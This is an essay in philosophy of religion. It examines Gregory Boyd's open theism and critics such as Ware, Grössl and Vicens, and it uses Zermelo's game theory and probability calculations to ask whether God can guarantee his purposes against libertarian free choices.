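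Boyd tests the belief on the case of Zosia, a six-year-old Jewish girl whom two Nazi guards blinded with their bare hands in front of her mother. He argues that if God judged it better to allow this than to prevent it, then God's plan for the universe would have been worse had the guards spared her, a conclusion he finds incoherent. He thinks the guards had their reasons and that no divine reason lies behind them. He accepts that suffering is random in the sense that nothing in God's purposes explains why this happened to Zosia and not to some other girl nearby.

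Boyd nevertheless denies that Zosia's suffering was pointless. He holds that God had always known it might happen and had prepared a way to bring good out of it. On the traditional view, everything happens *for* a good divine purpose, but Boyd says that everything happens *with* one, because God brings a purpose even to events he never wanted. Boyd claims that this gives believers the same assurance as the traditional view without their having to say that God chose to allow each atrocity.

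The assurance is not the same, however. Two equally skilled doctors might both give every patient the best treatment there is, while one admits only patients she knows she can cure and the other treats everyone who comes. Only the first can promise that all her patients will recover.

The God of the traditional view is like the doctor who selects his patients. He allows an evil only if a sufficient good is available, so believers can be sure that any evil that actually happens has a sufficient good to go with it, even if countless possible evils have none. Boyd's God is like the doctor who treats everyone. If the guards are free to torture Zosia, he cannot stop them, whether or not a sufficient good is available afterwards. Boyd can therefore offer equal assurance only if there is a sufficient good for every evil that free creatures could *possibly* commit. This claim is far stronger than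 the traditional one, and God's intelligence does not make it true.

Boyd says that God's plan for a tragedy is as perfect as it would have been if God had allowed the tragedy for the sake of the good he brings from it. Even if this is so, it does not help with an atrocity from which no sufficient good could come. The God of the traditional view would not have allowed such an atrocity for the sake of any good, and even God's best possible response to it could be inadequate.

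Boyd could reply that a good can be "sufficient" in a weaker sense than his opponents require. They hold that the good must be great enough to justify God in allowing the evil, and that God could not have secured it as well without the evil. Boyd's God did not choose to allow this particular evil, so he has no such choice to justify. It might be enough if God could give Zosia a happiness after death that made her existence as a whole a great good to her, although it would have been better still if nobody had hurt her. A God with this power could perhaps do the same for the victim of any possible crime. This reply is the most promising for Boyd, and it fits his objection to Piper, since it does not imply that the world would have been worse without the crime. But it relies on God's power to give life after death and on the value of that life, rather than on his intelligence.

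It also leaves a hard case, the person who finally rejects God. In the 2003 paper, Boyd says that God creates people who might put themselves in hell, though their fate is not settled when he creates them. He counts this as an advantage over Molinism, whose God creates some people knowing that they will be damned. But it is difficult to see how God could respond to such a person's rejection so that their existence is good for them without their consent. God might still bring some good to others. In his verse, Paul speaks only of those who love God, so Boyd can keep that promise by limiting it to them. But then he cannot say that God responds to every event in a way that is good enough for everyone it affects.

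Foreknowledge has little to do with this. Boyd himself discusses the objection that it makes no difference whether God decided to allow Hitler's crimes an eternity or a week beforehand, if he could have stopped them at either time. A God who lacked foreknowledge but could interrupt any free action as it began would see the guards reach for Zosia. He could choose to let them continue only if he was able to bring a sufficient good out of it. As long as that good did not depend on further free choices, he could give believers the traditional assurance in full. Boyd is therefore right that his opponents' confidence need not rest on a settled future. It rests on God's ability to prevent evils, which Boyd has restricted to explain why God did not save Zosia.

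### Ware's objection about confidence in God

The Calvinist theologian Bruce Ware pressed the complaint about assurance in *God's Lesser Glory* (2000), writing that the God of open theism can only guess at much of the future and repeatedly finds that he was mistaken. Ware asked whether a believer can know that such a God "will triumph in the future just as he has promised". He thought the answer mattered for ordinary religious life. According to a Books At Glance summary, the book has chapters on harm to prayer, weakened confidence in God's guidance and despair amid suffering. A sympathetic review in Tabletalk (2003) reports his conclusion more bluntly, that a risk-taking God cannot promise anything because he can guarantee nothing.

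Boyd replies that Ware has imagined God as a worried human being. People worry about an uncertain future because they cannot think of everything, so a God who has thought of everything has no reason to worry. In The Other Journal, Boyd calls the objection an unintended insult to God's intelligence.

This is a good answer to the charge of guesswork, because a planner who has a response ready for each thing Anna might do doesn't need to guess which she will do. Boyd's three kinds of statement also answer the charge that events keep proving God wrong. Before nine o'clock, God believes that Anna might and might not answer. If she lets the phone ring, that belief was still true when he held it. Boyd does say that the Bible shows God facing disappointment and unexpected outcomes. But someone can know that an unlikely thing may happen, prepare fully for it, and still be disappointed when it does.

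Even Boyd's critics gave him some credit on this point. Taylor writes in Piper and colleagues that the degree of control Boyd claims for neo-Molinism must to some extent qualify the early criticisms of his work.

Ware's question about triumph is harder for Boyd to answer, because even a God who never worries or guesses can face situations in which no response leads to victory. Boyd would do better to say that God knew before creating the world that no such situation could arise in it. Believers who have reason to accept this can be as confident about the final result as Ware wants them to be. That reason has to come from something other than God's intelligence, perhaps from trust in his promises or in his judgement about what was worth creating.

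Open theists also point out that many traditional Christians fail to meet Ware's standard. Sanders (2002), in *Be Wary of Ware*, says that several of Ware's criticisms apply equally to traditional Arminianism, the Protestant view that people have libertarian freedom and God foreknows how they will use it. Boyd likewise says that every view on which people have such freedom must give up complete divine control. An Arminian who accepts this cannot use Ware's argument against open theism without explaining how foreknowledge alone would restore the guarantee. Ware can say that God will certainly triumph because he believes that God controls every detail of what people do, but he must also say that God controlled what the guards did to Zosia.

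## When a plan for every move guarantees the result

Unlimited intelligence does not guarantee victory, because a situation might arise in which no response is good enough. For games like chess, mathematicians have worked out exactly when a player can be certain of winning, and this depends on the rules and the position, not on the player's intelligence. Anyone who compares God to a chess master therefore has to assume that the game can be won from the master's position, as well as that the master is skilled enough to win it.

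### One plan for every pattern of choices

To state exactly what a winning strategy requires, let *p* stand for a plan, and let *c* stand for a complete pattern of choices, which covers what the other side does in every position they might face. A free person need not have settled on any such pattern, but whatever they do will fit at least one. Two claims about plans and patterns are easy to confuse:

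- *One plan for all:* there is a *p* that reaches the goal against every *c*.
- *A plan for each:* for every *c*, there is a *p* that reaches the goal against it.

The planner has a winning strategy only if a single plan *p* works against every choice *c*. If each choice merely has some plan that works against it, the planner may have to know *c* before choosing *p*. David Hunt used rock-paper-scissors, a game of this kind, against open theism. Every move loses to another, but no move beats all three.

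One plan can contain many responses. Anna's caller has a single plan, to phone and then visit if necessary, but how much of it the caller carries out depends on Anna's choice.

The definition works for any number of opponents, although chess has only one. We can treat everyone whose choices the planner does not control as a single other side, and count storms and other chance events among its moves. These people don't have to work together or even know there is a game, because the plan has to succeed against every combination of their possible choices.

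### Zermelo's theorem and the possibility of a draw

The German mathematician Ernst Zermelo published the first theorem about such games in 1913, using chess as his example. Schwalbe and Walker (1997), in *Zermelo and the Early History of Game Theory*, translate his paper and correct several later accounts of it. Zermelo wanted to define a winning position without psychological notions such as the "perfect player". He defined White's position as winning if White can force checkmate "independently of how black plays". He counted games that never end as draws.

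The Hungarian mathematician László Kalmár gave a clear general statement of the theorem in a paper of 1928–29. In any game of this type, exactly one of three things is true of each position:

- White can force a win.
- Black can force a win.
- Each player can avoid losing, so neither can force a win.

The theorem covers games in which two sides take turns, both see every earlier move, and chance plays no part, so it does not cover rock-paper-scissors.

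Zermelo did not determine whether White can force a win from the starting position in chess, Black can, or each side can force at least a draw. He remarked that chess would no longer really be a game if anyone answered this exactly. If neither side can force a win, even a player who knew every possible move and the best reply to each could not be sure of winning, because an opponent who made no mistakes would hold the game to a draw.

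A reader who commented on *God in Check* objects that an equal opponent can always force a draw against a perfect chess master, so Geach's comparison puts God too close to human beings. The reader assumes that chess is a draw when both sides play perfectly. Even if it is, Geach and Boyd could choose a different game. In Maharajah and the Sepoys, one player has a full set of chess pieces and the other a single, very powerful piece. The player with the full set has a winning strategy simple enough to memorise. A mediocre player who had learned it would be certain to win, which even a perfect player of ordinary chess might not be.

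The same problem affects James's expert, who "infallibly" checkmates a novice. If chess is a draw with perfect play, the novice has at least one move at every turn that avoids defeat, and might happen to choose it. If the novice picks at random from 30 legal moves at each of 40 turns, and only one move each time is good enough, the chance of picking correctly every time is less than one in 10^59. The expert would almost certainly win, but the victory would still depend on the novice making a mistake. James needs a game that the expert can win however the novice plays.

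Zermelo was more interested in how long a forced win takes. He argued that it never takes more moves than there are positions in the game, because if a position came up twice, White could have won sooner by playing the first time the way White played the second time. Another Hungarian mathematician, Dénes König, objected in 1927 that this assumes Black would also play the same way both times. Kalmár closed the gap by proving that a player who can force a win can do so without repeating a position. He also showed that such a player can choose every move by a rule that depends only on the current position.

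König proved a related result that John von Neumann had suggested to him. If each position allows only finitely many moves, a player who can force a win can say in advance how many moves it will take at most. This may not be possible when the options are unlimited. In a game where the opponent begins by naming any whole number and can then delay defeat for that many turns, the other player is certain to win after finitely many moves but cannot set a limit beforehand. Boyd's player could likewise be certain of winning even if there were no longest possible game.

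### Whether anyone has solved chess

To solve a game is to determine mathematically how it ends from the starting position if both sides play perfectly (Dornbusch, 2026, *Elon Musk affirme que les échecs seront « entièrement résolus »*). The computer scientist Jonathan Schaeffer and his colleagues solved checkers in 2007 and found that it is a draw. Nobody has solved chess. In September 2026 Elon Musk predicted that chess would one day be solved as checkers has been, and Chess.com disputed this, according to Gomez (2026), in *Chess Website Humiliates Elon Musk on X*. Neither side suggested that chess had already been solved.

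Computers have worked out every significant position with seven pieces or fewer, counting the kings. In one of these, White can force checkmate but needs 549 moves. For the full game, most experts think that moving first gives White a small advantage, but not enough to force a win. If they are right, a chess master who begins from the usual position cannot have the kind of certainty that Geach and Boyd want to illustrate.

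Chess.com told Musk that solving chess would mean mapping every possible game, and that there are about 10^40 times as many games as atoms in the observable universe. Musk replied that the number of legal positions is what matters, and that it is far smaller. Kalmár's result supports Musk on this point. A winning player needs to look only at the current position, so a strategy can be a table with one reply for each position, however many games lead to it. The rules that end long or repetitive games as draws complicate this slightly. By one estimate, chess has roughly 5 × 10^44 positions, which is still far too many to list.

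Musk also said that very few moves in chess are not "utterly stupid", and Dornbusch agrees that only a few are serious in any position. This leaves a player fewer moves to consider making, but a winning strategy must still have an answer to every stupid move an opponent could make. Stupid moves are usually easy to punish in chess, but a planner who wants things to end well for everyone may find people's foolish choices harder to deal with than their sensible ones. James said that God has to prepare only for alternatives that really tempt someone. This helps the planner only if people can't choose what doesn't tempt them.

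### A small game worked backwards

Chess is too large to analyse completely, but a game with four positions shows how the method works. The planner is a caller who wants Anna to know by evening that her brother is in hospital. The human side is Anna and a cousin who may think Anna should be spared the news for a day.

| Position | Who chooses | Possible moves |
|---|---|---|
| P0 | the caller | phone Anna (to H1), or ask the cousin's permission (to H2) |
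| H1 | Anna | answer (to Goal), or let the phone ring (to P1) |
| H2 | the cousin | give permission (to P1), or refuse it (to Failure) |
| P1 | the caller | go to Anna's house (to Goal), or ask the cousin's permission (to H2) |

Suppose the visit cannot fail, and that if the cousin refuses, the caller will respect the refusal and say nothing until tomorrow. From which positions can the caller be certain of reaching Goal?

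We can build the set of winning positions from the rule Kalmár used to describe it. We start with Goal, then add any position where the caller chooses and *at least one* move leads into the set, and any position where someone else chooses and *every* move leads into the set. We continue until there is nothing left to add.

1. P1 goes in, because from there the caller can go to Anna's house.
2. H1 goes in, because Anna can move only to Goal or to P1, and both are already in the set.
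3. P0 goes in, because the caller can phone Anna and so move to H1.
4. H2 stays out, because the cousin can move to Failure.

The caller therefore has a winning strategy, which is to phone Anna and go to her house if she doesn't answer. Anna will hear the news either way, and she decides only how she hears it. In the earlier notation, *F* has two members, both in *E*.

A plan that begins by asking the cousin also has a response for every case, but she can defeat it by refusing. The winning strategy works partly because it never leaves the decision to her.

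The caller can still succeed after reaching H2, even though it is outside the winning set. Zermelo assumed that the players' interests are strictly opposed, and the caller would fail against a hostile cousin, but the actual cousin may be kind and say yes. For positions outside the set, the analysis shows only that the caller's success depends on someone else's choice.

### Almost-sure and probable success

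In another version of the game, the caller is abroad and cannot visit, so the only move from P1 is to phone again, which leads back to H1. This version also removes the deadline, so Anna's hearing the news at any time counts as success.

Starting from Goal, we now can't add anything to the winning set. H1 can be added only if P1 is already there, P1 only if H1 is, and P0 only if one of the others is. Kalmár requires the *smallest* set that fits his rule, which here contains only Goal, so we can't add H1 and P1 together and let each justify the other. This makes sense because Anna could let the phone ring forever. Each unanswered call would lead to another chance, but the caller would never reach her. In Zermelo's terms, such a game is a draw.

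The caller may still be very likely to succeed. Suppose that each time the phone rings, there is a 0.1 chance that Anna answers, however often she has ignored it before. The chance that she has not answered after *n* calls is then 0.9ⁿ, which is about 35% after 10 calls and about 0.5% after 50. This chance approaches zero as the calls continue, so with no limit on their number, the probability that she eventually answers is 1.

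This is almost-sure success. It falls short of sure success because an endless series of refusals remains possible, even though its probability is zero, just as a fair coin tossed forever could come up tails every time. *F* therefore contains a course of events outside *E*. Any deadline brings the probability below 1. A caller with time for only 50 calls succeeds about 99.5% of the time.

Patience makes success almost sure only if the chance on each call does not shrink too quickly. Suppose that Anna becomes more set in her refusal, so that her chance of answering starts at 0.1 and halves after every call she ignores. Even if the caller goes on forever, the probability that she ever answers is only about 19%. More generally, as long as she is never certain to answer a particular call, eventual success has probability 1 only if the chances on successive calls add up to an unlimited total.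 A constant chance of 0.1 meets this condition, but chances of 0.1, 0.05, 0.025 and so on never add up to more than 0.2. Someone who argues that God will win a person over because he has unlimited time must therefore assume something about how people change as they go on refusing.

Any such argument also assumes that free choices have definite probabilities. Some libertarians accept this, since a choice can be likely without being determined. A planner with a winning strategy does not need the assumption, because the strategy works for every possible course of events, however likely each one is.

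Finally, suppose that calling carries a small risk. On each call there is a 0.10 chance that Anna answers, a 0.01 chance that she gets annoyed and changes her number, so that the caller can never reach her, and a 0.89 chance that she lets it ring. Let *x* be the caller's chance of eventual success. The caller can succeed if Anna answers now, or if she lets it ring, which leaves the caller with the same chance *x* as before. So *x* = 0.10 + 0.89*x*, which gives *x* = 0.10/0.11, or about 91%.

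Success here is only probable, however long the caller persists. After 50 calls, there is only about a 0.3% chance that the matter is still open. In the remaining cases, the caller has usually succeeded but sometimes failed for good. A 1% risk of permanent failure on each call grows to 9% overall because the caller keeps calling. To reduce the overall risk to 1%, the caller would have to cut the risk on each call to about 0.1%.

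A believer might reasonably trust a God who was almost sure to succeed, and perhaps one who was only very likely to. But James and Boyd describe a God who is certain to succeed.

### Does the master need to know the opponent's strategy?

*God in Check* argues that knowing all the possibilities is not enough, even for a perfect player. Suppose each side has made five moves, and several strategies fit what the opponent has done so far. According to the paper, God cannot tell what his sixth move should be unless he knows which of these strategies the opponent is following. He might choose a move that suits one strategy and be checkmated because the opponent was following another. The paper concludes that God needs middle knowledge, which would tell him the opponent's strategy from the start.

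A player in a winning position does not need to know the opponent's strategy, because by definition some move keeps the position winning whatever the opponent does. Similarly, when Anna's caller picks up the phone, Anna may be about to answer or may have decided to ignore all calls that morning. The caller does not have to find out which, because phoning first works in both cases. Anna's intentions make a difference only through what she does, and the caller can respond to that when it happens.

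If a chess master can beat any strategy that he knows his opponent is following, then at least one sixth move must work against all of those strategies, even if the best move against each is different. Suppose that no sixth move gave him a forced win. Then the opponent could avoid defeat whichever move the master made. A plan to answer each move with the right defence would be a strategy that the master could not beat, even if he knew it in advance.

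In games of this kind, if there is a plan that works against each pattern of choices, there is also a single plan that works against all of them. This is a problem for the writer's claim that a God with middle knowledge could always defeat his opponent. If God could beat every strategy the opponent might use, he has a winning strategy and does not need middle knowledge. If he could not beat some strategy, middle knowledge does not guarantee victory, because the opponent might be using that strategy.

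The writer is right that knowing a free choice in advance would often be useful. A master in a drawn position could win by setting a trap if he knew his opponent would fall into it. Anna's caller could safely ask the cousin's permission after learning that she would give it. But a planner needs such knowledge only if he lacks a winning strategy. The argument also depends on the two sides taking turns. The writer's objection is correct for rock-paper-scissors, where both players choose at once and no single plan beats every choice.

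### Announcing how the game will end

Geach's Grand Master also announces the square on which he will give checkmate, which narrows what counts as success. In the original small game, the caller can visit Anna. If the caller announces beforehand that Anna will hear the news at her own front door, her hearing it by phone no longer counts.

P1 is still a winning position, since the caller can go to the house from there. H1 is not, because Anna can answer the phone and spoil the announcement, and H2 is not, because the cousin can refuse. P0 leads only to H1 and H2, so the caller cannot guarantee the announced result. The caller also could not have guaranteed that Anna would hear by phone, because she can let it ring. The caller can be certain that Anna will hear the news one way or the other, but not which way.

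In chess, the opponent can make the Grand Master's announcement false by resigning before the pawn reaches its square. The Grand Master would still win, but not in the way he said he would.

Geach is right, however, that a master who can force the announced checkmate loses nothing by announcing it. A winning strategy works against every move the opponent could make, including those of an opponent who knows the whole plan and tries to stop it, so secrecy helps only a player who depends on the opponent making a mistake.

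Geach's example of playing against Bobby Fischer makes the announcement seem easier than it is. Fischer might well have named the pawn that would give mate and then succeeded, but only because Geach was so much weaker. Fischer would have been relying on a prediction about how badly Geach would play. Geach's God cannot break his word, so he cannot rely on such predictions. He can promise only what no combination of free choices could prevent.

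### Rhoda's creation game and Lee's objection

In "Beyond the Chess Master Analogy", a chapter in *Creation Made Free* (2009), edited by the theologian Thomas Jay Oord, Rhoda proposed that open theists should draw on game theory more widely. A reviewer in *Zygon* reports Rhoda's suggestion that God plays a "creation game", which free agents make complex, meaningful and beautiful by taking real risks. According to Lee's *Googol-part Fugue* (2013), Rhoda used the political scientist Steven Brams's theory of moves, which studies players who look ahead to each other's moves and countermoves. Rhoda suggested that God could set up cycles of rewards and punishments that guide people's decisions.

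Chess is an imperfect model here because one player's gain is the other's loss, while open theists believe that God wants what is best for people and that people can come to want it too. A planner whose interests overlap with the other side's may do much better than a worst-case analysis suggests. In the small game, the cousin may want what is best for Anna, and the caller may be able to persuade the cousin that this means telling Anna the news.

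Lee is astonished that an open theist would appeal to game theory. He says the theory assumes rational actors, who always choose whatever best achieves their aims given the information they have. His example is Mr Spock from *Star Trek*. An observer who knew everything Spock knew could predict exactly what he would do. Captain Kirk is more like the free agent of open theism, because even a God who knew everything up to the moment of Kirk's decision could not be certain what he would decide. Lee infers that a game theorist must regard Kirk as less than rational, and that without rational actors game theory "simply cannot apply".

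This is not true of winning strategies. Zermelo set out to define a winning position without reference to how well or sensibly the players play. Schwalbe and Walker point out that he, König and Kalmár did not ask how a player should behave to do well. That question became central only with von Neumann's 1928 work on how players' decisions depend on one another. The caller's plan to phone and then visit succeeds whether Anna ignores the phone after careful thought, on a whim or for no reason. So Lee's objection does not affect James, Geach or Boyd, provided God has a winning strategy.

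The objection has more force against a plan that relies on rewards and punishments. Suppose the caller offers the cousin a reward for giving permission. If she is like Spock, and wants the reward more than she wants to protect Anna, she is bound to agree. The move to Failure is then removed from the game, H2 joins the winning set, and asking her is safe. But if she is free in the libertarian sense and can still refuse, the move to Failure remains, however generous the offer. Lee is right that Rhoda cannot hold both that incentives guarantee the result and that people are free to act against them.

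Incentives could still change how likely each choice is. Suppose Anna's caller has only ten calls to make, all risk-free. If some inducement raises her chance of answering each call from 0.1 to 0.3, the chance that she ignores all ten falls from about 35% to about 3%. Lee himself describes Rhoda as trying to explain only a "degree" of providence, and incentives that usually work would provide that. This also fits Rhoda's 2013 paper, in which God sometimes acts "efficaciously", doing enough to ensure an event, and sometimes only "persuasively", contributing to it without ensuring it. Offering someone a reward they can turn down is persuasive action in this sense.

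Lee also exaggerates how predictable rational people are. Rationality does not settle which of two equally good options a person takes. Lee accepts this when he imagines a perfected humanity whose free choices everyone could foresee, since he says they would need a rule for picking among equally good options. In rock-paper-scissors, a rational player even has a reason to be unpredictable, because an opponent could exploit any regular pattern. So an open theist can say that Kirk is rational and that nothing determines what he does, at least when he has comparably good reasons for more than one course of action.

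Lee thinks the theory of moves would suit his own side better, because it might show how people could freely do what God has determined. A rational actor might always carry out God's good intention while thinking only of his own interests, much as Adam Smith's merchants benefit society without meaning to. A God who arranged rewards for such people could be certain of the result, but open theists reject this compatibilist account of freedom.

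## Ends that depend on free consent

A chess master with a winning strategy can force checkmate however the opponent plays, so the win does not require the opponent's consent. But many open theists say that God created the world to have friends, and nobody becomes a friend without consenting. Mullins and Sani (2021), in *Open Theism and Risk Management*, define God's most central purpose as entering into friendship with as many human persons as possible. They say that because such friendships involve trust and cooperation, God had to create people with libertarian freedom.

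Mullins and Sani call a possible history in which this purpose fails a "dark timeline". In some dark timelines, nobody ever gets the chance to accept God's friendship, for example because the universe collapses soon after the Big Bang and life never appears. God can rule these out without anyone's help by choosing suitable initial conditions. In others, everyone gets the chance and refuses. These are harder to rule out because people would cause the failure by using the freedom that friendship requires.

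### Whether everyone could refuse

If Anna can refuse God's friendship, and so can everyone else, it doesn't automatically follow that they could all refuse. In musical chairs with five players and four chairs, any one player can get a seat, but all five can't. Someone who wants to keep the guarantee might suppose that refusals have a similar limit, so that once enough people have refused, the rest will accept.

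Suppose God has guaranteed that at least one person will accept his friendship, and that people face the choice one at a time, with Anna last. Everyone before her has refused. If Anna can also refuse, God never had a guarantee. If she cannot, her acceptance would not be free in the libertarian sense, so it would not be the friendship God wanted.

Creating new people forever would not restore the guarantee. However many people have refused, the next can also refuse, so in one possible history everyone refuses. In the earlier notation, *F* always has a member outside *E*.

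If Anna formed a character that made her unable to turn God down, the problem moves back to the free choices that formed it. She could have chosen differently then, and so could everyone else. God could instead have made her unable to refuse from the start, but open theists who think love has to be free would not count the result as love.

### Boyd on predicting large groups

Boyd nevertheless thinks God was certain from the beginning that he would have a people for himself. In a passage of *Satan and the Problem of Evil* that ReKnew's *The Open View and Predestination* adapts, he gives two grounds for this. One is that groups are more predictable than individuals. Sociologists, advertisers and insurance companies can accurately predict how large groups will behave, even when they can't predict what any one member will do. God knows human beings far better than a sociologist does, and he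 set the limits of their freedom himself. Boyd concludes that God foreknew that "a certain percentage range" of people would accept his love, but not which people.

His other ground is God's knowledge of his own character. Before creating anything, God knew that he would refuse to give up, even if whole generations rebelled, and that he was willing to do whatever it took, for as long as it took, to achieve what he wanted.

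The statistical argument relies on the fact that the total for a large group can be predicted reliably without knowing what any individual will do. Suppose that 10,000 people each have a 0.3 chance of accepting God's friendship, and that their choices are independent, so one person's choice does not affect anyone else's chances. On average 3,000 will accept. The number will fall outside the range from 2,800 to 3,200 only about once in 80,000 cases, and the chance that all 10,000 refuse is about 1 in 10^1549.

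Boyd is defending certainty, but each of the 10,000 people can still refuse, and nothing about the group prevents them all from doing so. The prediction is reliable because the chance of universal refusal is 1 in 10^1549, which an insurer can safely treat as zero.

Boyd's own example from Exodus illustrates the difficulty. The Israelites rebel so badly that God is ready to destroy them and start again with Moses. Boyd says the rebellion surprised God, presumably because it had been such a remote possibility, and remarks that "sometimes the improbable comes to pass". If so, universal refusal could come to pass too. Starting again would also have required Moses's consent, but Moses persuaded God to spare the people instead. The story shows, as Boyd intends, that God carries on when people thwart him, but here God does so with the help of a man who could have refused.

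### The argument against limited-risk open theism

Grössl and Vicens (2014), in *Closing the Door on Limited-Risk Open Theism*, conclude that Boyd must give up either the guarantee or libertarian freedom. They call his position limited-risk open theism because, on this view, God risks many painful and evil events but not the central purpose. On high-risk open theism, by contrast, every creature could reject God's friendship. As Mullins and Sani explain, this rather misleading name does not mean that failure is likely, and the philosophers who hold the view, such as William Hasker, think the chance of it is tiny.

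In outline, the argument against Boyd is this:

1. On the limited-risk view, God could guarantee at creation that he would have a people for himself.
2. People join this group only by free decisions, and God does not determine who will join.
3. God could therefore have the guarantee only if free decisions were "statistically determined", so that the proportion of people who accept had to fall within a certain range.
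4. If people have libertarian freedom, the proportion does not have to fall within any such range.
5. So God could not guarantee at creation that he would have a people for himself.

Step 3 requires much more than an accurate forecast. Suppose that at least 2,800 of the 10,000 people *have to* accept, and that the first 7,200 refuse. The remaining 2,800 must then all accept, whatever they want, so the refusals of strangers have taken away their power to refuse. If each of them can still refuse, the number who accept could be 2,000, or none, and the range was only a very good prediction.

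Boyd could make the weaker claim that the proportion only has to be above zero. This would leave almost everyone free in almost every history. But if everyone before Anna had refused, she wouldn't be free to refuse, and God's success would depend entirely on the one person who wasn't free.

Oord's *Statistics & Free Will* offers a possible defence of Boyd. Oord imagines that about half of the eligible people marry each year for three decades. Skeptics about free will might infer that half the population is fated to marry, but Oord replies that averages describe what people freely choose and do not force any particular person to choose it. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that predictable groups can't have free members, but it also supports Grössl and Vicens. If the marriage rate merely describes people's choices, it cannot constrain next year's choices, and it would fall to zero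 if everyone decided to stay single. Boyd needs a statistic that limits what people can do, and Oord rightly denies that any exist.

### How likely it is that everyone refuses

Even if God cannot rule out universal refusal, it may be so unlikely that believers have no reason to worry about it. This depends on how likely each person is to accept, whether anything could influence everyone at once, and whether people become harder to win over as time passes.

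Suppose each person has only a 0.001 chance of accepting. If 10,000 people choose independently, the probability that they all refuse is 0.999^10,000, or about 1 in 22,000. With 100,000 people, it is less than 1 in 10^43. God's purpose is therefore very likely to succeed when enough people choose, even if almost everyone turns him down.

However, they protect it only in a minimal form. Mullins and Sani say that God wants as many friends as possible, yet they count the purpose as failed only if he ends up with none. If each of 10,000 people has a 0.001 chance of becoming his friend, God will have ten friends on average, and the probability that he gets fewer than ten is about 46%. So an open theist who calls the risk of failure negligible needs to say how many friends would count as success.

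The calculation also assumes that people choose independently, which is doubtful. People learn what to think about God from their parents, teachers and churches. Grössl points out that open theists have no guarantee that even the Church will escape corruption. Suppose there is a 0.02 probability that a shared influence of this kind leads everyone to refuse. The probability of universal refusal is then at least 0.02, however many people there are. Increasing the population from 10,000 to 10 billion lowers it only from about 0.02004 to 0.02.

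This floor exists only if the shared cause reduces everyone's chance of accepting to zero. If it reduces the chance to one in a million, the probability that 10,000 people all refuse while the cause is at work is still about 0.99, but for 10 million people it falls to about 0.000045 again. God could therefore overcome a strong bad influence by creating more people, but not an influence that left nobody any chance of accepting. It is also debatable whether people under such an influence refuse freely or whether something prevents them from accepting. If something does, God may be able to remove it, as he could prevent the early collapse of the universe.

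Boyd's appeal to God's persistence raises the question of what happens over time. As with the repeated phone calls, trying forever makes success almost sure only if the chances do not shrink too quickly, and the attempts can just as well be offers to successive people or generations. Suppose that the chances of acceptance are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, so that the chance numbered *n*, counting from *n* = 2, is 1/*n*². The probability of refusal each time is

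1 − 1/*n*² = (*n* − 1)(*n* + 1)/*n*².

If we multiply these probabilities from 2 up to *N*, most of the factors cancel, leaving (*N* + 1)/(2*N*). The probability that everyone has refused is about 0.545 after ten offers and about 0.5005 after a thousand. It never falls below 1/2, so even if God made offers forever, there would be a 1/2 chance that he had no friends.

With a slower decline, persistence can be almost sure to succeed, even though people still become harder to win over without limit. If the chances are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the probability that everyone has refused by the time the chance falls to 1/*N* is 1/*N*, which approaches zero. So even if God never gives up and hearts harden with time, the outcome depends on how quickly they harden, and nothing Boyd says about God's character settles that.

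If God never stops trying, as Boyd suggests, he never finally fails. But that is compatible with an endless history in which no one becomes his friend, which would fall well short of what Boyd promises.

### Whether free choices have probabilities

These calculations give each free choice an objective probability, a chance that belongs to the situation itself rather than merely reflecting someone's ignorance. Many libertarians accept that free choices have such chances, partly because we are usually more motivated to choose some options than others. If Anna wants to forgive her brother much more than she wants to stay angry, she seems more likely to forgive him. Conti, in *Against an Argument for Objective Probabilities of Undetermined Choices*, argues that this argument from motivation is unsound.

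Leigh Vicens, Grössl's co-author on the paper against Boyd, also doubts that we have good grounds for believing in these probabilities. In *Objective Probabilities of Free Choice*, Vicens (2015) considers two arguments for them. The first is that our reasons seem to push us with particular strengths when we deliberate, and probabilities would explain this. The second is that probabilities would give reasons a place in the causal order as we know it. Vicens argues that neither introspection nor the metaphysics of causation supports particular objective probabilities for free choices. Anna can feel a strong pull toward forgiveness even if there is no fact that her chance of forgiving is 0.7 rather than 0.8.

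Others have asked what would happen if the same choice could be replayed many times. Suppose God returns the world a thousand times to the moment before Anna decides whether to forgive her brother, and each time she chooses afresh. If she forgives him in about 70% of the replays, and the proportion stays there as the replays continue, she seems to have had a 0.7 chance of forgiving him all along. The philosopher Peter van Inwagen thinks a settled proportion would be evidence against her having control over the choice, since her behaviour would resemble the tosses of a weighted coin.

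Pruss (2022) finds a problem with this. Anna might also choose the same way every time, or the proportion might never settle. Making the same choice every time would suggest that something compelled her, so it would count against her control as well. But the possible outcomes cannot all count against the same hypothesis. If a settled proportion and a constant choice both count against Anna's control, a proportion that never settles must count in favour of it. Pruss sees no good reason to think that it would, and it is hard to see why Anna would have more control over her choices if they showed no stable pattern.

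*A New Role for Rollbacks* supports van Inwagen's position with a different argument. It argues that if objective probabilities govern everything that happens, people cannot act otherwise, because certain overall proportions in a long series of replays have a negligible probability. For instance, if Anna has a 0.7 chance of forgiving on each occasion, there is almost no chance that she would forgive in only 10% of a million replays. But a negligible probability isn't an impossibility, and the question is whether she can refuse on one occasion, as she could on each replay. An open theist who accepts probabilities can therefore reasonably resist the argument, though not by treating very improbable outcomes as impossible, since this would concede the point about Anna's abilities.

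Boyd might reply that sociologists do find stable rates in large groups. But Grössl suggests that statistical foreknowledge may be possible only for unfree behaviour that results from habit. Marriage rates, for example, might be steady because upbringing and custom determine most of what leads people to marry. We can't tell from the statistics alone how much of the behaviour was free in the libertarian sense. Accepting God's friendship is supposed to be a free decision if anything is, so the sociologists' evidence may not apply to it.

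If free choices have no probabilities, open theists who admit the possibility of failure also face a problem. Hasker says that God knows the objective probability of each possible future. Without probabilities for free choices, there would be no fact about how likely universal refusal is, so Hasker could not call it negligible. The case against Boyd would be unaffected, because it requires only that universal refusal be possible.

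Hasker, however, needs only a lower limit on each person's chance of accepting, not an exact figure. If each chance is at least 0.001, and the choices are independent, the probability that 10,000 people all refuse is at most about 0.000045. Such a limit is easier to believe than a precise number for each choice. But it still has to be justified, and an open theist who thinks free choices have no probabilities cannot use it.

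### Accepting a small risk of failure

Hasker answers the objection by admitting, somewhat reluctantly, that God could fail. Mullins and Sani quote his statement that failure would be so improbable as to be negligible, "even if it is admitted to be possible". They take this wording to show that he does not fully endorse the high-risk view, and they suspect that most open theists secretly hold the limited-risk one. If everyone can refuse, though, Hasker has no reason to hesitate over the possibility of failure, but he does have to defend his claim that it is negligible.

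A Christian who believes that many millions of people have accepted God's friendship has some evidence for this claim, since so many acceptances would be astonishing if each person's chance of accepting were minute. But because these acceptances all belong to a single history, we can learn a good deal from them about how people respond in the conditions that actually arose, and very little about how likely it was that some shared influence would turn everyone away. We would need to compare many histories to estimate that likelihood.

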